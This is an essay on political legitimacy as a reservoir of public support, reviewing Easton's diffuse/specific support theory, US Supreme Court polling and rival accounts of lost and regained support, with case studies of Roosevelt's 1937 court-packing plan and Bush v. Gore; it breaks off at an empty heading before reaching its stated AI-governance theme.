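# Legitimacy as a reservoir of political support: how institutions lose it, how fast it returns, and what this implies for expert crisis governance of AI

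## What it means to call legitimacy a reservoir

In political science, an institution has legitimacy to the extent that people believe it has the right to decide and that they should obey it. Many researchers think of this belief as a reservoir of goodwill, which an institution builds up over years and relies on when it does something unpopular. The idea comes up most often in discussions of unelected bodies, such as courts, central banks and health agencies. It also underlies a worry that specialists who ran the response to an artificial intelligence (AI) emergency, while elected politicians had little say, would use up public acceptance faster than it could return.

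Many Americans who think the Supreme Court was wrong in 2022 to overturn Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right, still say that a president must obey the Court. In a Marquette Law School poll that CNN (2025) reported, 62% of Americans opposed the 2022 decision and 83% said that a president must follow the Court's rulings. If both figures are shares of all adults, at least 45% of adults hold both views, because the two shares add up to 145%.

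She has a low opinion of what the Court is doing, so she lacks *specific support*, which is approval of an institution's decisions or of the people now running it. But she still thinks its rulings bind, which is a sign of *diffuse support*, a loyalty that does not depend on liking the latest decisions. Political scientists call it acquiescence when she dislikes a ruling but goes along with it because of who made it. James Gibson, a political scientist who has studied opinion about the Court for decades, said in Pacific Standard's *Supreme Confidence* that a person may disagree with a case and "still believe the integrity of the institution ought to be maintained".

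### Easton's theory

The distinction comes from David Easton, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, in his 1965 book *A Systems Analysis of Political Life*. Easton treated politics as a system with a feedback loop. People make demands and offer support, the authorities turn these into decisions, and people's reactions to the decisions shape their next demands and support. He wanted to know how such a system lasts when it constantly disappoints large numbers of people. Many political orders have survived long runs of bad results, which they could not have done if people's support depended only on being satisfied. Easton argued that people also hold "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will", which lets them tolerate decisions that they oppose or that hurt them.

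People can support some parts of a political system and not others. Easton's *authorities* are the people in office now. The *regime* is the set of arrangements under which they hold office, which *Political Support*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, divides into goals and values, norms, and the structure of roles. The *political community* is the group of people who share a political life under those arrangements. For the woman who hates the abortion ruling, the nine justices are authorities, the Court's place in the Constitution is part of the regime, and the United States is the community. She can want the justices replaced and still support the Court as an institution.

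Easton revised the theory ten years later in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written in the aftermath of Watergate, the scandal that drove President Richard Nixon from office. In a note, he wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or administration to distrust of all of them. In his terms, the damage would then have spread from the authorities to the regime, which is much more dangerous for a political system.

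The revised theory divides diffuse support for authorities and regimes into legitimacy and trust. Legitimacy in this narrow sense is a moral conviction that it is right to accept and obey them because they fit one's own idea of what is proper. Trust is an expectation that they will look after one's interests even when nobody is watching. People acquire both partly in childhood and partly from long experience of how institutions treat them. Someone could regard a court as rightful while expecting little good from it. Easton distinguished both from compliance, since people also obey out of fear. Survey researchers usually use "legitimacy" to mean diffuse support as a whole.

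In *Supremely Polarizing*, a short book on partisanship and the Supreme Court, Davis and Hitt (2026) compare this loyalty to that of sports fans. People who grow up with a team stick with it through defeats and bad seasons, but their loyalty begins to weaken when losing becomes routine or the owners let a beloved player go.

### Four claims in the image

To call legitimacy a reservoir is to make four claims, and the evidence may support some of them and not others. The first is that support is a stock that persists between decisions, so its level this year depends mostly on its level last year rather than on the week's news. The second is that the stock absorbs unpopular decisions, so people who have more of it accept rulings that others would resist. The third is that unpopular decisions deplete the stock, and the fourth is that it then refills slowly, over years rather than weeks.

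The claim that a reservoir of support absorbs discontent is in tension with the claim that discontent draws it down. Gibson and Nelson's *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court* describes the conventional theory of court legitimacy, in which a "reservoir of goodwill" keeps dissatisfaction with rulings from lowering legitimacy. Davis and Hitt instead read Easton as saying that diffuse support changes as specific support builds up or drains away over time. Scholars who both call legitimacy a reservoir can therefore disagree about whether a deeply unpopular ruling will lower it.

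Some simple arithmetic shows why the speed of refilling matters so much. Suppose that support, *S*, runs from 0 to 100 and tends to return to a baseline, *B*. Each year it recovers a share *r* of the gap between its current level and the baseline (the recovery rate), while unpopular decisions cost it *d* points. Then:

next year's support = *S* + *r*(*B* − *S*) − *d*

Suppose the baseline is 60 and one decision lowers support to 50. With a recovery rate of 0.2, support regains 2 points in the first year and is still about 3 points below the baseline after five. With a rate of 0.7, it is 3 points below after only one year. If the institution keeps making unpopular decisions, support settles *d*/*r* below the baseline, where recovery offsets the loss. If those decisions lower support by 2 points a year and the recovery rate is 0.2, that is 10 points below. An institution could therefore keep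 making unpopular decisions indefinitely without running out of support, as long as each lowers support only a little or recovery is quick. This assumes that a baseline exists. On a rival view, in which support is a running tally of past performance, lost support stays lost until better decisions make up for it.

### Measuring the level

Researchers measure diffuse support for a court by asking whether people would weaken or abolish it for displeasing them. For *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson asked 1,013 American adults in February 2023 to rate three statements on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. The statements were that it might be better to "do away with the Supreme Court altogether" if it began making many decisions that most people disagree with, that justices "who consistently make unpopular decisions should be removed",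 and that the Court "ought to be made less independent" so that it pays more attention to what people want.

Disagreeing with these statements counts as support for the Court, which makes published tables easy to misread. Nelson and Gibson (2020), in *Measuring Subjective Ideological Disagreement with the US Supreme Court*, explain that their "supportive" column counts replies that favour the Court, whatever the statement. Gibson turned the three answers into a scale from 0 to 1, on which the average American scored 0.55. The answers were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency across items with a maximum of 1) of 0.77.

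People answering the question have to imagine a court that makes unpopular decisions and say whether it should survive intact. In principle this separates loyalty from satisfaction, because even someone happy with the court has to think about being disappointed. But a person who is furious about a real ruling may take "unpopular decisions" to mean that ruling, and her answer will then partly reflect her anger.

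Approval questions are about the present. The Marquette poll asks how far people "approve or disapprove" of how the Court "is handling its job", and Gibson (2017), in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments*, warns against reading the answers as a verdict on the institution. Approval also doesn't simply track how many rulings people like. In the July 2026 Marquette Law School Poll (2026), majorities favoured 11 of the 13 decisions it covered from the term just ended, yet only 47% approved of the Court's work. Results also vary by pollster. For September 2026, Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, reports 43% approval, while Chalfant (2026), in *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*, reports 34% from Gallup. That nine-point gap is as large as many of the losses that commentators describe as crises,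 so following one pollster's series over time is safer than comparing levels across pollsters.

Questions about trust or confidence fall somewhere in between. Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, used a 2001 national survey to compare the usual question about confidence in the Court's leaders with several measures of legitimacy. Answers to the confidence question reflected both short-term and long-term judgments. This makes it harder to compare institutions, because the long-running surveys on governments and central banks mostly ask about trust. A fall in trust may mean that people have lost their loyalty to the institution, or only that they dislike what it did that year.

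Whether an institution appears to have lost public support can depend on the question a poll uses. In September 2025 the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) asked 1,043 adults whether they approved of the Court's work and whether a president who loses a case there must obey the ruling. Half approved, and 84% said the president must obey. Among Democrats, 19% approved and 92% said the president must obey, so the Court had lost most of its support among them by the first measure, even though they were its firmest supporters by the second.

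Some of those Democrats were surely thinking of Donald Trump, who was in office. But in all eight polls in which Marquette had asked the obedience question since 2019, under presidents of both parties, at least 70% of each party's voters said the president must obey the Court. Naming the president seems to matter. In *Americans Continue to Agree*, a poll by the advocacy group States United Democracy Center with the survey firm YouGov, 55% of Republicans said in May 2026 that Trump should respect court rulings against his administration, whereas 80% of Republicans in Marquette's poll had said that "the president" must obey the Supreme Court. Only 15% disagreed in the YouGov survey, so much of the difference probably comes from people who took no side, which Marquette's two-way question does not allow.

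Obedience is also a weak test of legitimacy. Gibson told Pacific Standard that he prefers to track opinion on changing the Court's structure, such as by adding term limits, and by that measure its support looks much weaker. Conway reports that 79% of Americans favour limiting the justices' terms and 53% favour adding justices. But some people may want term limits because they value the Court and hope to restore its standing, and a survey question about term limits alone won't distinguish them from people who want to weaken it.

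### Telling the two kinds of support apart

Researchers had doubts about the distinction between diffuse and specific support almost from the start. In a 1972 study of Congress, Roger Davidson and Glenn Parker pointed out that it rests on people's motives for supporting an institution, which are hard to observe, and they chose not to measure motives at all. Easton quoted their objection in 1975 and found an example of the problem in research on the Supreme Court. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus had defined diffuse support as the degree to which people think a court does its job impartially and competently. The political scientist Edward Muller's classification treats that as a rating of performance, and so a form of specific support. This would explain why Murphy and Tanenhaus's measure tracked people's views on policy more closely than the theory predicted. Other studies from the same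 years, which used different questions, found only a weak relation between the two kinds of support.

Some of the first direct tests took place in West Germany. Pool (1974), in *The Discriminability and Dimensionality of Political Support*, reported on a pilot study of 259 people in a conservative village, a left-wing working-class district and a university with a radical student movement. They rated the police, judges, administrative officials, civil servants and members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, on trustworthiness, fairness and quality of work. People mostly gave each body similar ratings on all three qualities, and their ratings differed more between bodies. If they had separated rightfulness from performance, they might have rated a body as fair but bad at its work. For members of the Bundestag, the correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 depending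 on education, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The order of the questions cannot explain this, because Pool asked about the trustworthiness of all five bodies and then the fairness of all five, which should have made the bodies look alike rather than the qualities. Respondents did, however, mark their answers on a single sheet, where they could compare and adjust them. About 40 minutes later they gave a general opinion of the Bundestag on another scale. Among people without the *Abitur*, the school-leaving certificate for university entrance, this opinion correlated only weakly with their earlier ratings, at roughly 0.3. An attitude that is meant to last for years should be more stable than that. Pool suspected that many had misunderstood the new scale. He had also picked the three places to include plenty of opposition to the system, so the results are weak evidence about West Germans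 in general. They do suggest that asking people to rate an institution's fairness is a bad way to measure attitudes deeper than a judgment of its performance. Survey statements about abolishing or curbing a court avoid part of this difficulty, because respondents judge what should happen to the court instead of how good it is.

Even with better wording, researchers need a panel study, in which they survey the same people repeatedly, to tell which attitude moves the other. Most evidence on public opinion comes from repeated cross-sections, in which researchers survey new people each time and so see only the net change. If a ruling makes 20 people in a hundred lose their loyalty to a court and 20 others gain it, two cross-sections will show no change.

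Changes within a group are harder still to interpret. In Gibson's separate samples, the share of self-described Republicans who gave no supportive answer to any of the three statements about the Court fell from 43.4% in 2022 to 23.2% in 2023. Individual Republicans may have warmed to the Court, or some who disliked it may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. The change may also be partly chance, since Gibson cautions that some of these groups are small. Interviewing the same people again would help to distinguish these explanations, and would show whether the people whose approval fell first were the ones whose loyalty fell later. However, some people drop out of repeat surveys, and those who leave may well be the more disaffected.

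*Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used a panel of this kind, with two rounds of interviews in West Germany between 1974 and 1976. It tested the view that people acquire their support for the political system early in life, and that this support resists change in adulthood and does not depend on how the government performs. It found no evidence for this view. Satisfaction with the government of the day affected people's attitude to the system, which is consistent with poor performance draining the reservoir. Their attitude to the system also affected how they judged the government. This second effect may be part of how a reservoir absorbs bad news, because people who are loyal to a system may judge a decision more favourably in the first place and so have less to forgive. It also means that approval ratings partly reflect loyalty to the system as well as specific support.

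The idea that the two kinds of support are independent persisted despite this result. Davis and Hitt write that the legitimacy theory of Gibson and his colleagues, for decades the leading account of public opinion about the Supreme Court, departs from Easton by largely treating them as independent. Davis and Hitt's own three-question measure of specific support reliably predicts how legitimate people think the Court is. We would expect this correlation if dissatisfaction reduces loyalty, but also if loyal people are easier to please, as the German panel suggests they are. Two rounds of interviews, as in West Germany, can show that support fell but not whether it later recovered. To learn that, researchers have to question the same people before a disputed decision, soon after it, and a year or more later.

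## Rival accounts of how support is lost and regained

Researchers who agree that institutions have a stock of diffuse support disagree about how much of it an unpopular decision removes, how quickly support recovers and whether there is a baseline for it to return to.

Support can run out altogether if an institution upsets people every year and recovery is slow. With a baseline of 60, a cost of 10 points a year and a recovery rate, *r*, of 0.5, support settles at 40. With a recovery rate of 0.1, the gap would have to reach 100 points before recovery could keep pace, and support would run out long before that, in the ninth year. (These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are only illustrative.)

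A real institution would probably lose support more slowly as its support ran low. The equation subtracts the same 10 points however much support is left, but people who have already given up on a court have no more loyalty to withdraw, so later decisions should reduce support by less.

### Positivity theory

According to positivity theory, which James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira developed to explain opinion about the US Supreme Court, an unpopular decision may barely reduce support for a court and may even increase it. People who like a ruling give the court credit and think no more about it, while people who dislike it pay more attention and so see the robes, the courtroom and the grand building. These symbols remind them that judges are supposed to be different from politicians, which makes them less inclined to blame the judges. Loyalty to a court also affects how people see events. Gibson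 and Caldeira used this idea in *Confirmation politics and the legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court* to study whether Americans wanted the Senate to confirm Samuel Alito as a justice.

Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting*, studied the effect of court symbols such as the robe, the gavel and the cathedral-like building. Among people who had seen the symbols, greater disappointment with a ruling no longer made them readier to challenge it, as we would otherwise expect it to. This is evidence about acquiescence more than about the stock of support, since people can stop resisting a ruling without becoming more loyal to the court.

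If positivity theory is right, the equation's term for support lost through a decision is close to zero, and for some decisions it is negative. A court would then build support by using its authority. One that avoided controversy might build less, because fewer people would see it at work and learn to think of it as special.

Much depends on what people hear when they pay attention. Davis and Hitt point out that journalists, law professors, politicians and even some federal judges now criticise the Supreme Court as partisan. Someone who follows the news about a ruling she dislikes may therefore come to see the Court as much like Congress. Other unelected bodies, such as central banks and health agencies, probably get less of the protection the theory describes, because they have few symbols that set them apart from the rest of government.

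### Values-based regeneration

Courts might also survive unpopular rulings because the damage is real but heals. Mondak and Smithey (1997), in *The dynamics of public support for the supreme court*, asked why support for the Court was usually high and changed little. Earlier studies suggested that people's reactions to rulings affect their later support, and that bad reactions have a stronger effect than good ones. The Court agrees with the public more often than not, but that may not be enough to maintain support. Suppose a court makes ten important decisions a year and the public likes six of them. If each popular decision adds 1 point of support and each unpopular one subtracts 2, the court loses 2 points a year, and a stock of 60 will be gone in 30 years.

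Mondak and Smithey argued that support regenerates because people who value democracy see the Court as part of it, which restores their support after a disappointment. In the example, a recovery rate of 0.25 would stop the fall at 8 points below the baseline. Mondak and Smithey built a dynamic model on these assumptions and concluded that a court can be active and occasionally controversial and still keep high and stable support.

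Mondak and Smithey's model assumes that people punish a court for bad decisions more than they reward it for good ones, whereas Gibson and Caldeira's positivity theory assumes the reverse. If half of a court's decisions are popular and half are unpopular, positivity theory implies that its support grows, while Mondak and Smithey's assumption implies that its support would drain away unless something replenished it.

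In Gibson's account, the shock of a decision fades as people forget it, learn other things about the Court and stop hearing about the case in the news. Support replenishes, he says, because people still have the attachment to the Court that they formed early in life and want their opinion of it to be consistent with their democratic values. Researchers measure these values with questions about the rule of law, political tolerance and whether liberty matters more than order.

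If this is right, the people most committed to those values should recover the most support. The correlation between the values and support should also weaken just after a disputed ruling, while people are reacting to the news, and then strengthen again. Gibson found a strong correlation in early 2023, some months after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. But he knew of no survey that had measured it immediately after the ruling, so he couldn't tell whether it had ever weakened.

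The theory is hard to refute because nobody has said how long regeneration should take. Low support six months after a ruling could be a lasting loss or an unfinished recovery. The theory would be much easier to test with a recovery rate specified in advance.

Democratic values may also reduce support for a court. Davis and Hitt found that people who believe in the rule of law in the abstract give the Supreme Court more diffuse support, but that people who object to recent cases of executive overreach give it less. Someone who cares about the rule of law and thinks the Court is failing to defend it has a reason to withdraw support. These values may also be unstable. In Davis and Hitt's 2023 survey, Democrats were less committed to the rule of law in the abstract than Republicans were. If people's values shift with their party's fortunes at the Court, those values can't keep support at a fixed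 baseline.

### The running tally

On the running-tally view, support has no baseline to return to, so the equation has no recovery term and waiting does not restore it. Gibson thinks people will probably go on distrusting an institution even after they forget what turned them against it, because they fold their reaction to an event into an overall judgment and keep that judgment.

Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued that people base this tally on ideology. In *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* (2013), they used a national survey and an experiment to show that people think a court less legitimate the further its politics seem from their own. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the Supreme Court was conservative, and so looked for discontent among liberals. But some conservatives think the Court is liberal. Their discontent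 would offset that of liberals who think it is conservative, so a simple comparison of liberals with conservatives would find little difference.

In June 2012, a conservative Supreme Court upheld most of President Barack Obama's health-care law, a victory for Democrats. Johnston, Hillygus and Bartels (2014), in *Ideology, the Affordable Care Act Ruling, and Supreme Court Legitimacy*, surveyed 1,000 people in early July to see whether they had updated their views of the Court after a real decision. They expected the ruling to matter most to people who had heard about it but knew little else about the Court, because people who knew more would treat it as an exception and people who had not heard of it could not react.

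The results fitted this closely. Respondents took a ten-question quiz on politics, and 50% of the lowest-scoring third knew how the Court had ruled, compared with 85% of the middle third and 96% of the top third. Among people with middling scores, conservatives thought the Court less legitimate than liberals did, as if they had concluded from the ruling that the Court was liberal. Among the top fifth, conservatives thought it more legitimate than liberals did. In the lowest-scoring third, ideology made no difference to how legitimate people thought the Court was if they did not know about the ruling. Among those who did know, the very liberal and the very conservative differed by an estimated amount of nearly 30% of the legitimacy scale.

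Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey the same people before the ruling, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. Conservatives who already disliked the Court may, for example, have been more likely to notice that it had ruled against them. But it is hard to think of another explanation for the whole pattern. If their explanation is right, support for an institution that most people know little about will swing further with each decision than support for a familiar one.

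Gibson and Michael Nelson, another political scientist who studies the Court, rejected the idea that legitimacy depends much on ideology or satisfaction. In a 2014 article that Davis and Hitt quote, they wrote that any direct relationship between specific and diffuse support "is, at best, a small one". They later questioned the usual measure of ideological disagreement, which researchers calculate from respondents' own politics and where they place the Court. When Nelson and Gibson checked such scores with the respondents, 40% rejected them. Nelson and Gibson describe these errors as systematic, which means they could make a relationship look stronger or weaker than it is, whereas random errors would usually make it look weaker.

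Davis and Hitt think that Gibson and his colleagues have drawn too much from experiments in which people read about one disappointing ruling and stay loyal. Easton never expected one ruling to matter much, because he thought diffuse support was normally independent of performance in the short run. But he also thought that long discontent could "gradually erode even the strongest underlying bonds of attachment", and that sudden shocks could send support into steep decline. He suspected that these shocks were less rare than they seemed. An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot test whether years of discontent wear loyalty away.

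Davis and Hitt also doubt that questions about particular rulings detect discontent well, since many people who are unhappy with the Court don't follow its cases. They instead used five general questions about the Court, including whether people approved of it. On scales from 0 to 1, diffuse support was 0.62 higher among the most satisfied people than among the least satisfied, after controlling for party, views on abortion and other differences. Because loyal people are also easier to please, 0.62 probably overstates how much dissatisfaction reduces loyalty.

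Gibson has since moved some way towards his critics. In an experiment reported in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (Gibson 2024), people's evaluations of the Court usually changed first and could then, in perhaps extraordinary circumstances, weaken their loyalty. He thinks this happened with the abortion ruling. The two sides now mostly disagree about how much dissatisfaction it takes to weaken loyalty and whether loyalty comes back by itself.

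### Partisan sorting

So far, this section has treated public support as a single stock. Davis and Hitt argue that support for the Supreme Court now depends heavily on party. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and support for the court starts at 60 in both. If a ruling lowers support by 10 points in one party and raises it by 10 in the other, the national average is still 60.

Davis and Hitt expect this when losses pile up and keep falling on the same party. For most of the twentieth century, losses didn't follow that pattern. In 1964, 1984 and 2004, some justices voted more like the other party's appointees than like their own side's, so different rulings disappointed different groups. By 2024, the voting records of the two parties' appointees no longer overlapped. Most Americans don't follow individual cases, but they hear politicians attack or praise the Court and see news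 coverage that treats its work as a contest between the parties.

In Davis and Hitt's data, Republicans and Democrats gave the Court similar diffuse support from 2012 to 2016. By September 2020, nearly two years before the abortion ruling, Democrats were 0.11 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2020 figures come from a different survey, which may explain some of the change. In related work, Davis and Hitt attributed almost three-quarters of the party gap to differences in other attitudes, such as approval of the Court and cynicism about the justices' motives. This suggests that party loyalty affects support mostly by changing what people believe about the Court.

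The losses and gains need not be equal. Davis and Hitt expected Republicans to become more supportive after the abortion ruling, but found little sign that they did. If the losing side reacts more strongly than the winning side, sorting will lower average support as well as divide opinion.

Sorting can be hard to distinguish from a running tally, because most people agree with their party about controversial rulings. The best test is to look at those who don't. A Republican who supports abortion rights should have become less loyal to the Court in 2022 if she judges it by its rulings, but stayed loyal if she judges it by which party it helps. A change in the Court's majority would be another test. If people judge the Court by party, Democrats should come to support it more than Republicans do once Democratic appointees take control.

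Partisan sorting matters even when average support holds steady, because an institution needs acquiescence from the people who dislike its decisions. An institution with support of 60 in both parties is in a stronger position than one with 90 in one party and 30 in the other. Time alone may not close the gap between the parties. Davis and Hitt think it is unclear whether the Court's legitimacy can rebound while its balance of power remains so lopsided.

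### A lower baseline

A shock could also lower the baseline. If people form their attachment to a court while they are young, those who grow up when it is unpopular may never become as loyal as their parents were. Adults could change their minds about what kind of institution the court is. Someone who decides that the justices are politicians in robes may still believe it after their anger about a particular ruling has faded.

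At first, a lower baseline can look exactly like a slow recovery. Suppose a shock takes support from 60 to 50. If the baseline is still 60 and support recovers a tenth of the gap to the baseline each year, it reaches 51 after one year. It also reaches 51 if the baseline has fallen to 52 and support recovers half the gap each year.

| Years after the shock | Baseline still 60, *r* = 0.1 | Baseline now 52, *r* = 0.5 |
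|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 52.0 |

Support is the same in both cases after one year. After five years the difference is about 2 points, which is close to the limit of what a survey of 1,000 people can detect. But if recovery is slow, the institution can regain nearly all its support by avoiding further trouble for long enough. If the baseline has fallen, doing so will regain only 2 of the 10 points, and the rest will return only if people change their minds about what the institution is.

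A lower baseline also resembles a running tally, since support stays down in both cases. Popular decisions would help to tell them apart. On a running tally, support gained from a popular decision lasts until the institution does something unpopular. With a baseline, support drifts back down towards it after good news, just as it drifts back up after bad news.

### Legitimacy as political capital

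Before he developed the regeneration model with Smithey, Jeffery Mondak described legitimacy as political capital that an institution can spend. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (Fontana and Krewson, 2022) quotes his 1992 argument that the Supreme Court can win acceptance for unpopular rulings but "threatens its own institutional foundation" when it does so. Mondak called this "a type of gamble". People who trust the Court may come to accept a policy because the Court has approved it, but they may also judge the Court by how they feel about the policy.

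He tested the idea on a single class of undergraduates, using only decisions they were likely to oppose. Fontana and Krewson ran a larger test in February 2020 with a sample chosen to resemble American adults. They told 281 people that the Court had just ruled that universities could consider race in admissions, and compared their answers with those of 285 people who had read nothing about a ruling. Those who read about the ruling were more likely to think such policies constitutional and to support them. They were also more likely to think the Court decides on political grounds and is out of touch, and to say its future membership mattered to their vote for president.

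Support for the policy rose and opinion of the Court fell, as Mondak predicted, but the two effects occurred in different people. Democrats, who already tended to favour such policies, became more supportive and thought no better of the Court. Republicans thought worse of the Court and showed no statistically significant change in their views of the policy. The experiment had so few Republicans in each group that it could have missed a small change, but it found no evidence that the Court persuaded the people who came to think less of it.

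Saying that an institution "spends" legitimacy assumes that it gets something in return. The Republicans' reaction looks more like a loss of support with nothing gained. To show that a court spent its support, researchers would have to find people who accepted a policy because of the court and became less loyal to it as a result. The metaphor also implies that an institution can save its support by doing less, which would be wrong if positivity theory is right and people become loyal to a court by seeing it at work.

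It isn't clear that the Court lost any diffuse support in this experiment. The question closest to measuring diffuse support asked whether the Court should have less right to decide controversial issues, and the answers did not change significantly. The people who read about the ruling saw only a short description, without legal reasoning or the symbols central to positivity theory. Fontana and Krewson also could not tell how long the effects would last. They suggest the Court could protect its support by spacing out controversial decisions, which would work if support regenerates but not if support is a running tally.

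### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Several of these accounts could be true at once. For instance, support might regenerate among people who pay little attention to politics, while committed partisans keep a tally. Testing this would take long panel studies that cover quiet periods as well as disputes, and few exist. Even the data on average national support are patchy. In *Ideological divergence and public support for the supreme court*, Durr, Martin and Wolbrecht had to combine seventeen similar questions, which pollsters had asked 93 times in all, to get two readings a year from 1973 to 1993.

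| Account | What we should see after an unpopular decision | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity theory | Opponents of the decision lose little loyalty, and those who see most of the court's symbols lose least | Opponents who see most of the court's symbols lose as much loyalty as other opponents, or more |
| Values-based regeneration | Support falls, then returns without the help of popular decisions, especially among people committed to democratic values | Support stays low through years without new disputes, or returns no faster among those people |
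| Running tally | Support stays low until the institution makes popular decisions, and the gains from those last | Support returns during a quiet period |
| Partisan sorting | Support falls in the losing party and holds or rises in the other, even among people who disagree with their party about the decision | Both parties move together, or people who disagree with their party follow their own opinion |
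| Lower baseline | Support recovers part of the way and stops, and gains from later popular decisions fade | Support eventually returns to its old level without popular decisions |
| Political capital | Some opponents accept the policy because of the institution and become less loyal to it | Opponents become less loyal and still reject the policy |

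## The US Supreme Court in 1937 and 2000

Two conflicts that scholars often cite to show that a court's standing protects it are weaker evidence for a reservoir of support than they first appear. In 1937 President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who had recently won re-election in a landslide, tried to enlarge the US Supreme Court and failed. In 2000 the Court ended a disputed presidential election in favour of the Republican candidate, and a few months later Democrats seemed as loyal to it as before.

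### Roosevelt's plan

From 1935 the Court struck down a large part of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation and relief. According to American Heritage, this made the country angry at the justices. Roosevelt won re-election in November 1936 with about 60% of the vote. On 5 February 1937 he proposed a law that would let him appoint an extra justice for each one aged 70 or over who refused to retire. Six of the nine justices were that old, so the Court could have grown to 15.

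Congress had changed the number of justices before. According to The Nation's *When FDR Took On the Supreme Court*, Congress raised the number to ten during the Civil War, cut it to seven in 1866 to deny President Andrew Johnson any nominations, and restored two seats under his successor. Someone could therefore favour Roosevelt's plan without wanting to destroy the Court, although the plan's purpose was plainly to get a majority that would uphold the New Deal.

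While Congress was considering the bill, the Court began to rule in Roosevelt's favor. On 29 March it upheld a state minimum-wage law by five votes to four, less than a year after striking down a similar one, because Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides. In April and May it upheld federal laws on trade unions and old-age pensions. Justice Willis Van Devanter, a firm opponent of the New Deal, retired on 2 June, after Congress had restored full pensions for retired justices. *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* says that congressional Democrats delayed the bill until there was little reason left to pack the Court. In July the Senate sent the bill back to committee, which killed it.

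Support for Roosevelt's court-packing plan collapsed much faster in Congress than among the public. The Nation's *Court Packing Plan*, written during the fight, reported that an assured Senate majority of six had disappeared within two months. Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play* gives 47% for the plan and 53% against a month after Roosevelt announced it, and Americans remained closely divided until the Court's rulings made the plan moot. *Public Response to Proposals to Reform the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Gibson and Nelson, 2020) notes that Gallup never found a majority in favour in 1936 or 1937.

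Gregory Caldeira, who later helped to develop positivity theory, used these polls to study what had moved opinion. *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court* (Caldeira, 1987) draws on 18 national Gallup polls on the plan from early February to 10 June 1937, about one a week, which was often enough to see whether support changed after a particular event. He concluded that the justices' own behaviour and the mass media both had a crucial influence on public opinion. In his view, the Court outmanoeuvred the president and left him arguing for a radical change that he no longer seemed to need.

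Public opinion cannot have shifted very much overall if the country was closely divided throughout. Most Americans probably took a side early and kept to it, although American Heritage describes opinion as swinging to the Court's defence. A shift of a few points could still have mattered, because it gave nervous Democrats in Congress a reason to abandon an unpopular bill.

### Loyalty or a change of course

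If loyalty alone had protected the Court, its rulings in the spring of 1937 should have had little effect on opinion. Caldeira's result suggests that the Court saved itself partly by giving people what they wanted, which builds specific support. Roberts later wrote that he had cast his minimum wage vote in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the Court may not have changed course in response to the threat. But the public could react to the ruling only after it was announced in March.

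Loyalty may explain the first polls better than the later ones. In early March, before any of the friendly rulings, 53% of people with an opinion opposed the plan, although about 60% of voters had just chosen Roosevelt. Even if all the plan's supporters had voted for him, about a fifth of his voters must have opposed it (assuming Gallup's sample resembled the electorate). Some may have felt that nobody should tamper with the Court, while others may have thought Roosevelt already had enough power.

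Americans may also have disagreed with the Court less than the landslide suggests. In polls from 1935 to 1940, they gave moderate answers about labour, regulation and relief, and the Court had to change its doctrine comparatively little to satisfy them. If their complaints were only mild, they didn't need much loyalty to the Court to leave it alone.

Badas (2019), in *Policy Disagreement and Judicial Legitimacy*, found that people who supported New Deal policies were more likely to support Roosevelt's plan and to want Congress to pass it. This counts against the view that disagreement over policy doesn't affect loyalty to the Court, though New Deal supporters also tended to like Roosevelt and may have backed the plan because it was his. They were also more likely to want to limit the Court's power to strike down acts of Congress. Support for Roosevelt is a less likely explanation for this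 third result, because his plan would have left that power in place.

### Bush v. Gore

The November 2000 presidential election depended on Florida, where George W. Bush, the Republican, led Vice President Al Gore by a few hundred votes out of nearly six million. Florida's supreme court ordered a hand recount of disputed ballots. The US Supreme Court halted the recount on 9 December and three days later, in *Bush v. Gore*, ruled by five votes to four that the recount could not resume. The majority objected that counties were using different standards to decide which ballots counted, and said there was no time left to fix this. Gore conceded and Bush became president.

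Many commentators thought the Court had squandered its reputation. Justice John Paul Stevens made a similar point in his dissent, writing that the election's clear loser was public trust in the impartiality of judges (Dorf 2002, *Americans' Faith in the Supreme Court–and in the Constitution*).

Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*, used a national survey from early 2001 to test whether *Bush v. Gore* had damaged the Court's legitimacy. They found little if any loss, even among African Americans, who had voted overwhelmingly for Gore. According to Persily, Semet and Ansolabehere's *Bush v. Gore in the American Mind*, Gibson and his co-authors measured diffuse support with six questions about major changes to the Court's structure and functions, and compared the answers with surveys going back to 1987. Support had not fallen among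 Democrats since 1987, and it had risen among Republicans and independents.

Respondents were nevertheless divided about the ruling, which about 56% thought fair and 42% unfair. More than 86% of those who disagreed with it thought that the justices had followed their personal preferences, while 80% of those who agreed with it thought that the justices had followed legal principles. People who were more loyal to the Court also judged the ruling more favourably. The ruling could have affected their loyalty, but Gibson and colleagues concluded that the link existed mainly because loyalty affected how people judged the ruling. People who already trusted the Court assumed that it had acted on the law, and the attention to the case exposed them to the symbols that, according to positivity theory, build support.

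Other evidence from 2001 casts some doubt on that last step. In Ipsos-Reid's *Supreme Decisions* (2001), 64% of Americans approved of the Court's actions over the past year, but 93% said that partisan politics influenced its decisions at least some of the time, so at least 57% held both views. They were still aware of politics when they judged the Court, so they either approved of it for some other reason or didn't mind some partisanship.

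### The partisan reaction

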